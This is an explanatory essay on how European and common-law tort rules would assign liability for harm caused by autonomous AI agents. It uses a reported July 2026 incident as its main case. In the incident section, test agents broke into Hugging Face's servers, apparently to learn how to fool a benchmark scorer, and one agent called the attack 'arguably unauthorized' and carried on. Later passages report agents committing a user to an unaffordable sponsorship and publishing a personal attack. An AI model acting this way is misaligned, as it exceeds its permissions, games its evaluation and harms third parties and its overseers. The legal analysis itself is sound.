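# Can general tort law handle harm caused by autonomous AI systems?

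## General clauses, case law and special statutes

Tort law is the part of private law that decides when a person who harms another must compensate them, usually with money. The injured person brings the case and need not have had a contract with the other, as when a driver hits a pedestrian. Lawyers in France, Belgium and Germany, where private law rests on a written code, often call the field delict or extra-contractual liability. In England, most of the United States and other common-law countries, tort law comes mainly from judges' decisions.

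Most tort law is general and covers whoever causes harm, by whatever means. Legislators and judges worked out nearly all of it before software could act on its own. AI systems now drive taxis, write and run code and operate other people's accounts with little supervision. People harmed by such systems usually have to start with the older rules, because most countries have no liability statute written for AI. In 2019 a group of experts advising the European Commission concluded that the member states' existing rules gave victims of such technology at least basic protection, but warned that complexity, opacity and self-learning could leave some people without compensation they should get.

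### What a claimant has to prove

The person who sues, the claimant, normally has to show that the defendant acted wrongfully, that the claimant suffered a loss, and that the wrongful act caused the loss. Rüfner (2014) illustrates this with a teaching case in *Introduction to German Law*. T drives too fast, fails to see V crossing the road and runs V over. V, a self-employed lawyer, cannot work for six weeks and sues for €8,000 in lost profits and €10,000 for the suffering.

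The usual word for wrongful conduct is fault. A person is at fault if they break a specific legal rule, such as a speed limit, or fail to act as a reasonable person would. Common lawyers call the second kind of fault negligence. Their term "standard of care" means the level of caution that a court expects from a reasonable person in the defendant's position. This standard is mostly external, so a driver is not excused because he was inexperienced and honestly doing his best.

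Foreseeability also matters here, meaning whether a reasonable person in T's position could have expected harm of this kind. A speeding driver, for example, could obviously expect to injure a pedestrian. Foreseeability helps to settle whether the defendant was careless at all, since people don't have to guard against harm that nobody could expect. In many legal systems, it also limits how far liability reaches after the claimant has established carelessness.

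To decide causation, courts start with the but-for test, under which an act caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Suppose V had stepped out so late that a driver at the legal speed would have hit V just as hard. T still drove too fast, but the speeding did not cause the injury, so V's claim on that ground fails.

The type of loss also matters. V's €8,000 is recoverable almost everywhere because it follows from a bodily injury. Rüfner compares this with the case of an advertising firm that asks a bank for a report on a company it wants to do business with and gets a wrong one. Any money the firm loses as a result is pure economic loss, meaning lost money that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. Legal systems differ greatly in how readily they compensate it.

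A claimant also needs the right defendant. In another of Rüfner's variations, T drives well, but the brakes fail because E, an employee of DM Ltd., designed them badly. V suffers the same injuries but now has to seek compensation from E or DM Ltd. rather than T.

The claimant carries the burden of proof on all of this and loses without enough evidence. Legislators and courts sometimes lighten the burden with a presumption, a rule that treats a fact as proved unless the other side disproves it. They can go further and impose strict liability, which is liability without proof of fault. Belgium's new rules on parents use both. If a child of 16 or 17 wrongfully harms someone, the parents must pay unless they prove that they were not at fault themselves. If the child is under 16, they must pay even if they raised and supervised the child impeccably. Even under strict liability, the claimant still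 has to prove cause and loss.

### Broad clauses and a narrower one

A general clause is a broad rule in a civil code that makes anyone liable for harm caused by their fault, whatever the activity. The best known is Article 1240 of the French *Code civil*, which provides that any human act that harms another obliges the person whose fault caused the harm to repair it. Article 1241 specifies that this covers negligence and imprudence as well as deliberate acts, and Article 1242 extends liability to harm caused by people one is responsible for and things in one's custody.

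The wording of Article 1240 of the French Civil Code dates from 1804. Criminocorpus' *Le code civil* (2024) reproduces the official edition of that year, where the same sentence appears as Article 1382; the 2016 reform changed only the number. The clause was deliberately broad. Tarrible, who spoke on the draft before the legislature, praised a rule that would cover everything from homicide to a slight wound, and from a burnt building to a broken piece of cheap furniture. The clause does not list protected interests or separately require that the defendant owed this particular victim a duty. This is an advantage in AI cases, since a French claimant can rely on the clause without waiting for parliament to legislate on software. But the clause starts from a human act (*fait de l'homme*), so the claimant still has to identify something that a person or company did, and a machine's output alone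 is not enough.

Belgium used the same Napoleonic articles for more than two hundred years, until the end of 2024 (De Rey, 2025, *The Reform of Belgian Tort Law*). Book 6 of the new Belgian Civil Code replaced them on 1 January 2025. Its Article 6.5 restates the general clause that everyone is liable for the damage that their fault causes to someone else. Article 6.6 defines fault, which the French text never did, as the breach either of a legal rule that commands or forbids particular conduct or of the general duty of care that people owe one another in society. The code also adds criteria for judging whether someone has breached that general duty.

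German law is more cautious. Its *German Civil Code (BGB)*, has no single clause for all harm and instead offers several narrower routes:

- Under § 823(1), a person who intentionally or negligently, and unlawfully, injures another's life, body, health, freedom, property or "another right" must compensate the resulting damage.
- Under § 823(2), the same goes for a person who breaches a statute intended to protect others. If someone can break that statute without fault, compensation is still due only where there was fault.
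- Under § 826, a person who intentionally harms another in a way that offends good morals must compensate the damage, whatever form it takes.

V's claim fits easily into § 823(1), because T injured V's body. The advertising firm's claim does not, because the provision's list of protected interests does not include purely financial ones. The firm would need a contract with the bank, a protective statute, or proof that the bank intended harm. In France, the same firm could rely directly on Article 1240 and argue about fault and causation. A German court may therefore dismiss a negligence claim involving an AI system because no protected interest was harmed, a test that a French court would not apply, even though both countries would describe their systems as fault-based.

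### Judge-made law, and why the contrast is not clean

In common-law countries the ordinary tort claim is negligence, which lawyers divide into four elements. The defendant must have owed the claimant a duty of care, an obligation to protect this sort of person from this sort of harm. The defendant must have breached that duty by falling below the standard of care. The breach must have caused the harm, both under the but-for test and closely enough for the law to attach responsibility, which American lawyers call proximate cause. Finally, the claimant must have suffered actual damage. The duty element limits claims much as the German list does, since a court can exclude a class of claims by holding that nobody owed a duty in that situation.

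Judges developed these elements case by case and can change them, as the Supreme Court of California did in *Li v. Yellow Cab Co* (1975). In 1968 Nga Li turned left across three lanes of traffic in Los Angeles, and a taxi coming over the crest of a hill at an unsafe speed hit her car. The trial judge found both drivers negligent and awarded her nothing, because under the rule of contributory negligence a claimant who was at fault in any degree could not recover. That rule went back to an English decision of 1809, and by the 1840s English courts had softened it for cases where the defendant had the last clear chance to avoid the accident. The Supreme Court replaced it with a system that reduces the award in proportion to the claimant's share of the fault.

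The taxi company made the seemingly strong reply that the legislature had written the old rule into the Civil Code in 1872. California is a common-law state, but it has had a general negligence clause since then. Section 1714 makes everyone responsible for wilful harm and for injury to another through "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing one's property or person. The clause is partly French in origin. The commissioners who drafted the code cited Article 1383 of the Code Napoléon (now Article 1241) and its Louisiana counterpart alongside English and New York cases. The court answered that the 1872 legislature had meant to set down the common law in an orderly form and leave judges free to develop it, as they had been doing for decades. The text of § 1714 mentions only actual cause, and the courts had added duty of care and proximate cause.

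California's legislature has amended the general clause itself. The current text, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714*, states that the design, distribution and marketing of firearms are not exempt from the duty of ordinary care, and a further subsection overrides several named court decisions. Amending the clause is a middle way between leaving everything to judges and writing a separate statute, and there is no obvious reason why a legislature could not do the same for AI.

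Civil codes rely just as heavily on case law. The French text does not define *faute*, so judges had to. German judges have read "another right" in § 823(1) to include a general right of personality and, within limits, a business's right to carry on its trade, though the paragraph mentions neither. CMS's *Impact of the new Belgian tort law* (2024) reports that Belgium replaced 6 articles with 55, mainly to write down what case law already confirmed. Belgium's highest court had often required that a wrongdoer act knowingly and willingly. The new Article 6.6 omits this requirement, but some Belgian scholars think it survives in the rules on excuses.

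For a victim of an AI system, it matters less whether the rule comes from a code or case law than how many limits the law places on compensation for careless acts. France has few such limits, while Germany uses a list of protected interests and the common law uses the duty of care. In all of these systems, judges decide how the limits apply to new situations.

### Special statutes

Legislatures have also taken particular risks out of the general rules through special statutes, which are liability laws written for one sector or risk. The University of Texas School of Law's *German Legal Materials* lists separate German acts for road traffic, environmental damage and products, among others. Germany's Road Traffic Act makes the keeper of a car liable for injuries from its operation without proof that anyone drove badly. *Scientific Innovations in French Liability Law* treats the rules on nuclear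 energy, space activities, medicine and environmental damage as departures from the general principles.

Special statutes often settle in advance the points that are expensive to litigate, such as who pays and whether fault matters, but each covers only certain kinds of harm. A statute on cars, for example, does not help a person harmed by something else. Product liability, which makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defects in their products, has the widest reach, but it was designed for physical goods. General tort rules apply to harm that no special statute covers.

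### Why AI agents are awkward for these rules

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. The developer is the company that builds the model or system, and the deployer is the person or company that puts it to use. Sometimes the same company is both developer and deployer.

Autonomy causes the most direct difficulty. In V's case, T's driving is both the wrongful act and the harmful act. With an agent, a person sets a goal, the system picks the steps, and one of those steps does the damage. No human decided on that step, and perhaps nobody would have approved it. The claimant therefore has to show that an earlier human decision about training, testing, permissions or supervision was careless given what people could foresee at the time.

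Opacity is the difficulty of finding out why an AI system produced a given output or action. When brakes fail, an engineer can usually take them apart and find the flaw. A medical AI system that gives one wrong diagnosis may have no identifiable broken part, and it may answer differently when someone repeats the question. Claimants also often lack access to the records that exist, because the developer or deployer they are suing tends to hold them.

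Some AI systems keep changing after release through updates, further training or stored memories of earlier tasks. The system that caused the harm may therefore differ from the one the developer tested. The developer can argue that the system was sound at release, and the deployer can argue that it never altered the system's inner workings.

Finally, many parties contribute to an AI system. One company may train the model, another may build a product on it, others may supply data, hardware or connected tools, and a customer may write the instructions. Each can blame the others. The claimant must identify at least one whose own carelessness caused the harm, which takes information that an outsider rarely has.

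Each of these properties already exists elsewhere. Employees act on their own initiative, some drugs work in ways that doctors do not fully understand, animals learn, and a building site can have dozens of contractors. Tort law has rules for each of these cases, and several impose strict liability. Belgian law, for example, makes the custodian of an animal liable without fault. AI agents are unusual because they combine all four properties and can do a very large number of things before anyone checks.

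### The July 2026 incident

These rules can be applied to a July 2026 incident in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each of the benchmark's 898 tasks, a model must exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden answer as proof. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also sells to the public, and a research model that it never meant to release and that did most of the damage. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that it had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks and had run them without the filters that block such activity in its products, to find the upper limit of their ability.

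About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to carry out. OpenAI says the models inferred that the company might host ExploitGym's solutions. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research organisations that reviewed the episode at OpenAI's request, reached a slightly different view of the agents' purpose. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports their finding that the agents could already produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

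OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". That seems right about the choice of target, but a court would still want to know more. OpenAI had instructed the models to hack, though only inside a closed test environment, and Forlini notes that the company's technical report of 26 August left out the exact prompt. The record of what the agents did is unusually detailed, however. The outside reviewers had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning. In one passage that OpenAI published, an agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on towards its goal. Hugging Face had only the traces left on its own machines until OpenAI came forward.

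OpenAI was slow to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. The intrusion ran from 9 to 13 July, according to the timeline in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face detected and stopped it, then disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. An internal alert at OpenAI on 19 July led to an investigation, which traced the attack to the company's agents on 20 July. OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public the next day.

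Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious agent activity on 27 June and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. A month earlier, an internal team had seen agents access the internet without permission. OpenAI has conceded that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

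Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), written three days after the intrusion ended, reports that a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials were taken, with no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets. Later findings were more serious. According to Axios, the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers, gained access to production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, adds a database and five customer datasets that appeared to relate to benchmark material. The agents also got into accounts on four other services, so Hugging Face is not the only possible claimant.

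According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said publicly that he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. If he is right, a claim under § 826 BGB would probably fail, and negligence is the natural ground. Alabama's attorney general has since subpoenaed OpenAI, but a public investigation does not compensate anyone. Nobody was injured, and no machine is known to have been physically damaged. But Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised servers, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists, and outsiders now hold copies of its private code. A French court could treat all of this as damage under Article 1240 and move on to fault. A German court would first have to decide whether the agents had injured Hugging Face's property or "another right".

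## Deciding whether a developer or user was careless

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI and persuaded the court that its losses counted as damage, the court would next have to decide whether OpenAI was at fault by asking what a careful AI company would have done in OpenAI's place. The criteria in the new Belgian code are a good model of how courts reason under a general clause, since Belgian courts were already applying most of them.

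### The Belgian criteria

When no specific rule applies, a Belgian judge compares the defendant with a prudent and reasonable person in the same circumstances. FOD Justitie's *Wet houdende boek 6 “Buitencontractuele aansprakelijkheid” van het Burgerlijk Wetboek* (2024), the official text of the new Article 6.6, has five factors that the judge may take into account:

- the reasonably foreseeable consequences of the conduct
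- the proportion between the risk of harm, its nature and its extent, and the effort needed to avoid it
- the state of technology and scientific knowledge
- the rules of the trade and good professional practice
- the principles of good administration and good organisation

Foreseeability is the hardest factor to apply to systems that choose their own actions, but courts can often decide a case on the other four with little argument about foreseeability.

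The list is optional and open-ended. The drafters called it an aid that leaves the judge wide discretion, in the explanatory notes that the Belgian Chamber of Representatives published with the bill. They also accepted that nobody can look up beforehand what the general duty of care requires, because the judge decides that afterwards from the facts of the case. An AI company can therefore be at fault for something that no specific law forbade.

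The comparison with a prudent person leaves out personal traits such as temperament and intelligence but includes profession, training and experience, so a court would hold an AI developer to the standard of a competent developer. A mistake is not a fault if a prudent person could have made it too. However, even the slightest fault makes the defendant liable for the whole loss. Belgian law also treats omissions like any other conduct, while the drafters noted that English and German law set extra conditions for them. This helps claimants in AI cases, who will usually complain that someone failed to run a test, install a filter or have a person watch the system.

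The drafters conceded that Belgian courts had not often weighed the cost of prevention against its benefit, and that some scholars disliked the idea. They included it because a reasonable person would weigh the two. If prevention would have cost far more than the frequency and size of the foreseeable risk justified, the judge can find no fault. The cost includes slowing down useful work as well as money.

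The judge assesses the state of technology by what was known and reasonably accessible when the harmful act took place, regardless of what the defendant knew. A developer could not defend itself by saying that its staff had never read the published research on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. A claimant also could not rely on a safeguard that researchers published a month after the harm. Safeguards for AI can go from a research paper to a common product feature within months, so the exact date of the act could decide a case.

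The drafters referred to the best technique available at a reasonable cost. In Belgian medical cases, for example, a hospital is not at fault merely because it lacks a device that is not yet common in other hospitals. But a court held a hospital liable when an outdated heating pad without a proper thermostat burned a young patient.

Professional practice covers a sector's technical standards, customs and ethical rules, if a judge can derive a concrete rule of conduct from them. The test of good organisation applies mainly to companies and public bodies, and it would be useful to Hugging Face. A judge could ask whether the OpenAI staff who let the evaluation continue after the June alert knew that agents had already reached the internet without permission, and whether they had the authority to stop the test. The judge wouldn't need to understand how the model works to answer these questions.

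### Weighing cost against risk

In common-law negligence, the corresponding element is breach. The American judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, gave the best-known account of how to decide whether a breach occurred. In January 1944, a group of barges broke loose in New York harbour after a tug's crew had adjusted their lines. One, the *Anna C*, hit a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in her. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but her attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier and nobody was on board to notice the leak. She sank with her cargo of flour, and the court had to decide whether her owner had been careless in leaving her unattended.

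Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). A person who fails to take those precautions is careless if B is less than P multiplied by L. The court held that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, and left it to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

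The calculation is easy to apply to an AI agent if the numbers are available. Suppose a company uses an agent to pay invoices and manage customer records. Without human approval, there is a 5% chance each year that the agent will cause someone else a loss of €2 million, so the expected loss is €100,000 a year. Having a person approve the agent's actions costs €40,000 a year. If approval cuts the yearly chance to 1%, it avoids €80,000 of expected loss, more than it costs, so leaving it out is a fault. If it cuts the chance only to 4%, perhaps because the reviewer gets hundreds of requests a day and clicks through them, it avoids €20,000, and leaving it out is not a fault.

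Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so it makes sense to compare the cost of a precaution with the part of the expected loss that it avoids. With the company's figures, approval is worth its cost if it lowers the yearly chance of the loss by more than two percentage points. Read literally, Hand's formula compares the cost with the whole expected loss, and the company would be careless in both cases because €40,000 is less than €100,000.

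A claimant in the second situation should look for a cheaper precaution. If requiring approval only for payments and deletions costs €10,000 and also lowers the chance of harm to 4%, the company is at fault for not requiring it.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Yearly chance of the loss | Expected loss avoided | Fault to leave it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action, attentive reviewer | €40,000 | 5% → 1% | €80,000 | Yes |
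| Approval of every action, overloaded reviewer | €40,000 | 5% → 4% | €20,000 | No |
| Approval of payments and deletions only | €10,000 | 5% → 4% | €20,000 | Yes |

A court could establish some of these numbers much more easily than others. The cost of approval is mostly wages, and the agent's logs would show how many actions a person would have had to check. The size of the loss is harder to establish, because the claimant's bills show only the actual loss. The formula needs the loss that one could have expected beforehand, which may have been larger or smaller.

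The 5% is harder to estimate. A company that has run the same system for years may have records of incidents and near misses, but a new agent has none, and an update can make old records misleading.

The hardest figure to estimate is the chance of loss with approval in place, since nobody ran the system that way. An expert could show human reviewers a sample of logged actions and count how many of the harmful ones they stopped, but only with access to the logs. The court does not need an exact figure. In the first case, the result would be the same even if the claimant's expert had overstated the benefit of approval by almost half.

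Hand put no numbers into his formula. He relied on the crowded wartime harbour, the short January days and the attendant's made-up excuse for his absence. Judges in AI cases will probably do much the same, asking without numbers whether a precaution would have been a small burden and whether the danger was serious.

Scholars also disagree about whether the formula is a good definition of negligence, as *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) acknowledges. One objection is that it puts a price on lives and injuries. In the Ford Pinto case, *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, a California court treated Ford's decision to weigh human lives against the cost of fixing the car as callous indifference to public safety. The objection is weaker when an agent destroys data or wastes money, but it would apply fully to a medical system.

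### What other companies do

Courts often look at what others in the same business do, because common practice is easier to prove than the probability of harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* argues that developers, as experts, face a different standard from ordinary users. It adds that red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave before others do), risk analysis and outside audits are already becoming a baseline. A developer that skipped all of these would find it hard to show that it had been careful.

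But a whole industry can be careless. *Operational Agency* (2026) uses the example of tugboat operators, who had a duty to follow weather warnings by radio once receivers were available, whatever the custom of the trade. It argues that developers who have safety logs and risk assessments likewise have a duty to act on them. Hand cited an 1843 case in which a court held a schooner's owners liable for leaving nobody on board, although that was the custom in the harbour. He still thought custom might settle whether an attendant had to stay aboard at night. The power to overrule custom is important for AI because only a few companies build the most capable models, and their own practices make up most of the custom.

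Some authors want to give courts a more specific test. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers with four parts: constraint verification, epistemic transparency, runtime grounding and forensic logging. Roughly, the agent should check that its steps stay within the limits it was given, make clear how reliable its information is, confirm with the user before departing from the plan and keep records. Courts could apply this standard in practice, since an expert can find out whether an agent had to ask before committing its user to a payment. The standard would not help much with a harmful step that is within the agent's permissions and looks ordinary at the time.

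*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a proposal by the law professor Mihailis Diamantis to judge an AI system by the harm it causes, without examining its design. The system is reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average for the people and AI systems that do the same task. Suppose that people do 90% of a task and cause 4 accidents per million jobs, while AI systems do the other 10% and cause 1. The average is 3.7, so a system that causes 3.5 accidents passes, even though it causes far more than other AI systems. If AI systems later do 90% of the work, the average falls to 1.3 and the same system fails.

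The test therefore becomes stricter as AI spreads, without any change in the law. But it needs reliable accident statistics, and nobody has collected them for many of the tasks agents do. It also excuses a developer who omits a cheap fix, as long as the system beats the average. A Belgian court could not adopt it directly, because the drafters of the reform expressly ruled out holding a thing liable under the general clause.

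### When the defendant broke a specific rule

A claimant can avoid much of this argument by showing that the defendant broke a specific legal rule. In Belgium, such a breach is automatically a fault, so the judge doesn't ask what a reasonable person would have done or whether the rule was sensible. The defendant can still rely on a recognised excuse, such as force majeure, where compliance was impossible.

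The drafters require the judge to first examine how precise the rule is, because some statutes only repeat the general duty of care. Breaking one of those does not in itself prove carelessness, so the judge has to go back to the five factors.

German and American courts also ask whom the rule protects. Under § 823(2) BGB, the claimant must show that the statute was intended to protect people like them and interests like theirs. Under the American doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a safety statute without an excuse counts as negligence in many states if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of accident that happened and to protect people like the claimant. In California, the breach creates a presumption of negligence. Belgium has no separate requirement of this kind, although the drafters expected courts to consider such questions when interpreting a rule.

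The AI Act is the obvious place for a European claimant to look for a precise rule, but its duties vary a great deal:

| Duty in the AI Act | Precise enough for automatic fault? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on certain practices (Article 5) | Mostly yes | February 2025, one ban from December 2026 |
| Adversarial testing of the riskiest general-purpose models (Article 55) | Yes if the developer did none, otherwise no | August 2025 |
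| Keeping technical documents and logs (Articles 18 and 19) | Yes | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Risk management (Article 9) | Yes if the provider had no system at all, otherwise no | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| "Appropriate" measures by deployers to follow the instructions for use (Article 26) | No | December 2027 or August 2028 |

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices. Some are clear, such as indiscriminately scraping the internet to build a facial recognition database or using emotion recognition at work, while others, such as harmful manipulation, need more interpretation. None has much to do with an agent that deletes a customer's files or breaks into a server.

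The duties for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or assists in surgery, address harms closer to the usual kinds, but they are not in force yet. According to the National Law Review, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the Act in July 2026, a few days before most of these duties would have applied. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside products that EU law already regulates. Until then, a claimant can argue that a prudent company would already be meeting some of these duties, but cannot rely on automatic fault.

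Even after 2027, the precise duties may help less than they appear to, because many of them concern paperwork, and a missing document rarely causes an accident. A hospital patient could establish fault at once by proving that a provider failed to keep its technical file, and then lose on the but-for test because the misdiagnosis would have happened anyway. The duties whose breach is likely to cause harm, on testing, robustness and human oversight, mostly use vague words like "appropriate". The same problem arises in the United States. According to Yao, California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to have safety frameworks and report critical incidents. A late report would seldom cause an injury.

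### Compliance, codes and technical standards

A defendant who followed every specific rule may still have been careless. The Belgian reform's drafters noted that the case law had long held people to the general duty of care even when they complied with such rules. Belgian courts have applied this principle to a demolition contractor who kept to the conditions of its permit, and to railway companies that met the regulations for unguarded level crossings. An AI provider that fully complied with the AI Act could therefore be liable for ignoring a danger that the Act does not mention.

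Compliance is still good evidence of care. For example, a company that sells a tool for finding cancer in medical images might meet its legal duties and follow industry standards for training and testing. A claimant might say that the company should also have had a doctor review every image. If that would have raised costs sharply and caught few extra errors, a Belgian court could well find no fault.

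Voluntary documents can acquire legal force in the same way. Companies don't have to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, and nobody can sue them merely for not signing. But a code that several leading developers follow is an obvious source for a judge deciding what good professional practice requires. A developer that did less would then have to explain why its approach was just as careful.

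Technical standards work similarly and are more detailed. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the high-risk duties were postponed partly so that standards and guidelines would be ready, because these help companies turn the legal requirements into concrete steps. A finished standard could supply the detail that "appropriate" lacks. Ethical guidelines are less useful to a judge. For example, the EU's 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI call for transparency and accountability, but it is difficult to tell from those words what a developer should have done in a particular case.

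Companies strongly influence codes and standards, so they could end up writing the test for their own negligence. Under the tugboat case, a court can always decide that the standard was too low, which guards against this risk.

### Deployers are easier to judge than developers

Most deployers make decisions that a judge can understand without an expert. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The court faulted them for failing to check the cases and then continuing to defend them, not for using ChatGPT. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) states the underlying rule that the lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for its content, however it was drafted.

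Two incidents in Yao's paper are less settled. In one, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos and went to bed. By morning it had agreed to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs, which he could not pay. In the other, a software maintainer rejected an agent's code, and the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. Its operator had reportedly let it blog freely and had not read the post.

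In both cases, the missing precaution was for a person to spend a few minutes confirming the action before the agent signed a contract or published an article about a named individual. That burden is so small that the exact probability of harm hardly matters under Hand's formula. Harder cases will arise, such as when a small firm follows the vendor's instructions and cannot know that an update has made its agent less reliable. The firm would probably not be at fault, and the claimant would have to turn to the developer.

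A developer's decisions about data, training, testing or release are harder to fault. Each affects millions of uses, most of them harmless, and a change that prevents one failure may cause others or make the system less useful. The developer also holds most of the evidence. The cost of an extra month of testing is fairly easy to estimate, but perhaps nobody knows how many failures it would have found.

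OpenAI was both developer and deployer in the July 2026 incident, and Hugging Face would probably have a stronger negligence claim against it as a deployer. It would be very difficult to show that OpenAI trained its models carelessly. It would be much easier to argue that a company that removes the safety filters from hacking agents should make sure they cannot reach the internet, and should stop the test when its own monitoring raises an alarm.

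## Foreseeability when a system chooses its own actions

OpenAI would naturally reply that nobody could have expected its agents to attack Hugging Face. Defendants will probably make a similar argument in most cases about AI agents, because people use agents to avoid deciding every step themselves. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) compares agents with image generators. Nobody can tell which picture an image generator will make, but it will certainly make a picture. With an agent, even the kind of action is uncertain, because the choice is partly random and depends on earlier steps and the setting.

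A defendant who makes this reply can fail on one issue and succeed on another, because courts may consider foreseeability when deciding whether the defendant owed a duty or was at fault, how far liability reaches, and whether to accept an excuse.

### Duty and fault

Belgian law has the simplest foreseeability test. The defendant must have been able to foresee that its conduct could cause some harm, but need not have foreseen the exact harm, its extent or the particular victim. The judge considers what a reasonable person could have foreseen at the time.

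American courts may consider foreseeability three times in one case, under duty, breach and proximate cause (Abungu 2026, *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*). At the breach stage, juries look at the danger the conduct created. Abungu borrows an example from the law professor Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox, and the other hits a parked car and kills two teenagers. Both are equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same dangers, although the second will owe far more.

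The role of foreseeability in duty is more controversial. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co* (1928), railway guards helping a man onto a moving train knocked a package out of his arms. It contained fireworks, which exploded, and some scales further along the platform fell on Helen Palsgraf. New York's highest court rejected her claim by four votes to three. Chief Judge Cardozo held that the guards owed her no duty, since a reasonable person would not have foreseen danger to someone standing so far away. Judge Andrews, who dissented, thought people owe a duty of care to the world at large and that foreseeability should only help decide how far liability extends.

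The disagreement matters because a judge who finds no duty can end the case before a jury hears it. Most American states still consider foreseeability when deciding duty, though some, including Arizona and Wisconsin, have stopped. Abungu imagines an AI agent that schedules hospital operations and wrongly moves a critically ill heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. New York judges examine the facts of each case closely at the duty stage, so the developer could argue that nobody could have anticipated this particular error and might win without a trial. Oregon judges effectively presume a duty, so the case there would move on to whether the developer had been careful.

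### How far liability reaches

A careless defendant does not have to pay for all the harm that follows. The leading English authority on this limit is *The Wagon Mound* (1961), a decision of the Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia. In 1951 a ship's crew carelessly let furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, and molten metal ignited cotton waste floating in the oil, starting a fire that badly damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the defendant could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water, although anyone could have foreseen that it would foul the slipways.

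Under an older English rule, a defendant who could foresee some damage was liable for all the direct consequences, so the fouling would have been enough for liability for the fire. The Privy Council rejected that rule and limited liability to harm of a kind a reasonable person could have foreseen. Fire was a different kind of harm from fouling, so the wharf owner lost.

The owners of two ships damaged in the same fire also sued, and they won. The trial judge in their case found that the *Wagon Mound*'s engineer should have recognised a slight risk of fire. The Privy Council held in *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* that a reasonable person would not ignore even a small risk that he could remove without difficulty or expense. The two claims ended differently because the evidence about what the defendant should have known differed. The second decision will help people harmed by AI agents, since a developer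 can often prevent an unlikely action cheaply, for example by limiting which accounts an agent can access.

English courts also distinguish the kind of harm from the way it happens, but the distinction is hard to apply. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into an open manhole that workmen had left unattended, and an explosion burned him severely. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. Soon afterwards, in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, the Court of Appeal rejected the claim of a worker burned when a cover slipped into a vat of very hot liquid and caused an unforeseeable eruption. Burns from a splash would have been foreseeable there too. The results seem to differ because the judges described the harm as burns in the first case and as burns from an eruption in the second.

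Defendants in civil-law countries have less room to argue that harm was unforeseeable. French law limits damages to foreseeable loss in contract cases but not in tort. Belgian courts traditionally treated every necessary cause of the harm as equal, however remote. Article 6.18 of Belgium's new civil code now allows a judge to refuse liability if the link is so remote that holding the defendant liable would be manifestly unreasonable. The judge considers in particular how unlikely the harm was and whether the defendant's act contributed to it in any meaningful way. One example of unlikely harm from the parliamentary hearings was a man who had a fatal heart attack after seeing an accident that involved his car but not him.

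Belgian scholars have suggested how this might apply to AI. In their example, a junior analyst enters slightly wrong figures into a trading model. Months later, after several other teams have changed the data and the model, its trades contribute to a market crash. Making the analyst pay may be manifestly unreasonable. But the word "manifestly" restricts the exception to extreme cases, and a company that released an agent with obvious access to other people's systems could hardly rely on it.

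### How precisely to describe the harm

*Hughes* and *Doughty* show why the description of the harm can decide a case. The same scholars describe two ways to read the foreseeability requirement in Belgian law. On the first, nobody could have predicted what an opaque, autonomous system does, so the defendant was not at fault. On the second, if people who develop, supply or use a system should know that it may later behave harmfully, they can already foresee some kind of harm, so the requirement is met from the start. The scholars expect the courts to decide between the two.

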